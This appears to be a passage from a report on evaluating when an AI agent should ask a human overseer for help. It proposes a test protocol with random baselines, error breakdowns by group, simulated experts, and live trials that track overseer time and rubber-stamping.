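Testing an agent on separate questions also can't show whether it could have undone a mistake, or whether it asked for help in time.

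The answered share is a poor measure of a person's workload. Ten questions that take 30 seconds each use five minutes, while two takeovers that take four minutes each use eight. Counting requests makes the ten questions look like more work, although they take less time. Robot studies can also obscure this difference, as the policy-steering experiments did by counting a question as a single step. For someone concentrating on other work, being interrupted may also matter more than the minutes spent.

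### A test protocol

The developer should choose the score, the threshold and the penalty for asking before the final test, and run that test on new cases. The main result should be the average value of the outcome minus the penalty for asking. The developer should also report the error rate and the help rate, so that someone who uses a different penalty can redo the calculation.

Every trigger should face a **random baseline with the same help rate**, as well as always asking and never asking. The four cases with the mug, bowls, bins and drinks show why. If they are equally common, never asking is worth 0.70 on average and always asking is worth 0.90. A likelihood trigger with a threshold of 0.8 asks in three of the four cases and is also worth 0.70. Random asking in 75% of cases is worth

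(0.75 × 0.90) + (0.25 × 0.70) = 0.85.

The likelihood trigger uses as much of the overseer's time as random asking but gains nothing from it, because it asks in every case except the bowls. The right decisions are worth 0.92 and require help in only half the cases. This mix of cases exaggerates the trigger's weaknesses, but without the random baseline a developer might not notice them.

For longer tasks, a second random baseline should ask at the same step numbers as the trigger, but in randomly chosen runs. If the trigger does no better than this baseline, its benefit comes from asking at certain steps, not from selecting the runs that need help.

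The developer should then break down the results by option count and by stakes, since a good average can hide a group in which the agent is usually wrong. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 unsupervised actions in each group. The developer will probably have to create test cases for rare, serious mistakes, and should report the results on these cases separately because they don't reflect how often such mistakes occur in use.

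Unfamiliar cases need their own test, which could include new objects, new tools, unusual wordings and requests with a missing detail. If no expert is available yet, the developer can use a method from Danesh and colleagues. They train a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the training tasks, use the normal agent as the expert, and choose the trigger that works best for this pair. Methods that used this simulation came first in 14 of the 19 environments, and in most environments, using the real test conditions instead made little difference. They left out environments where they couldn't make the weak agent resemble the real one in an unfamiliar setting, so the method won't work everywhere.

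The last stage is to test the trigger in full runs with real overseers. Recorded runs aren't enough if the agent continues after getting help, as the change in ReDAct's number of calls showed. The developer should randomly assign tasks to the new trigger, the random baseline or no help, then compare how many succeed. Simulated experts can help find bad triggers with little effort, but Danesh and colleagues warn that they may not reproduce people's variability and biases. The developer should also record how long each answer takes, how often the overseer is wrong, and how often the agent uses the answer correctly. The test should last long enough to show whether overseers start approving requests without reading them.
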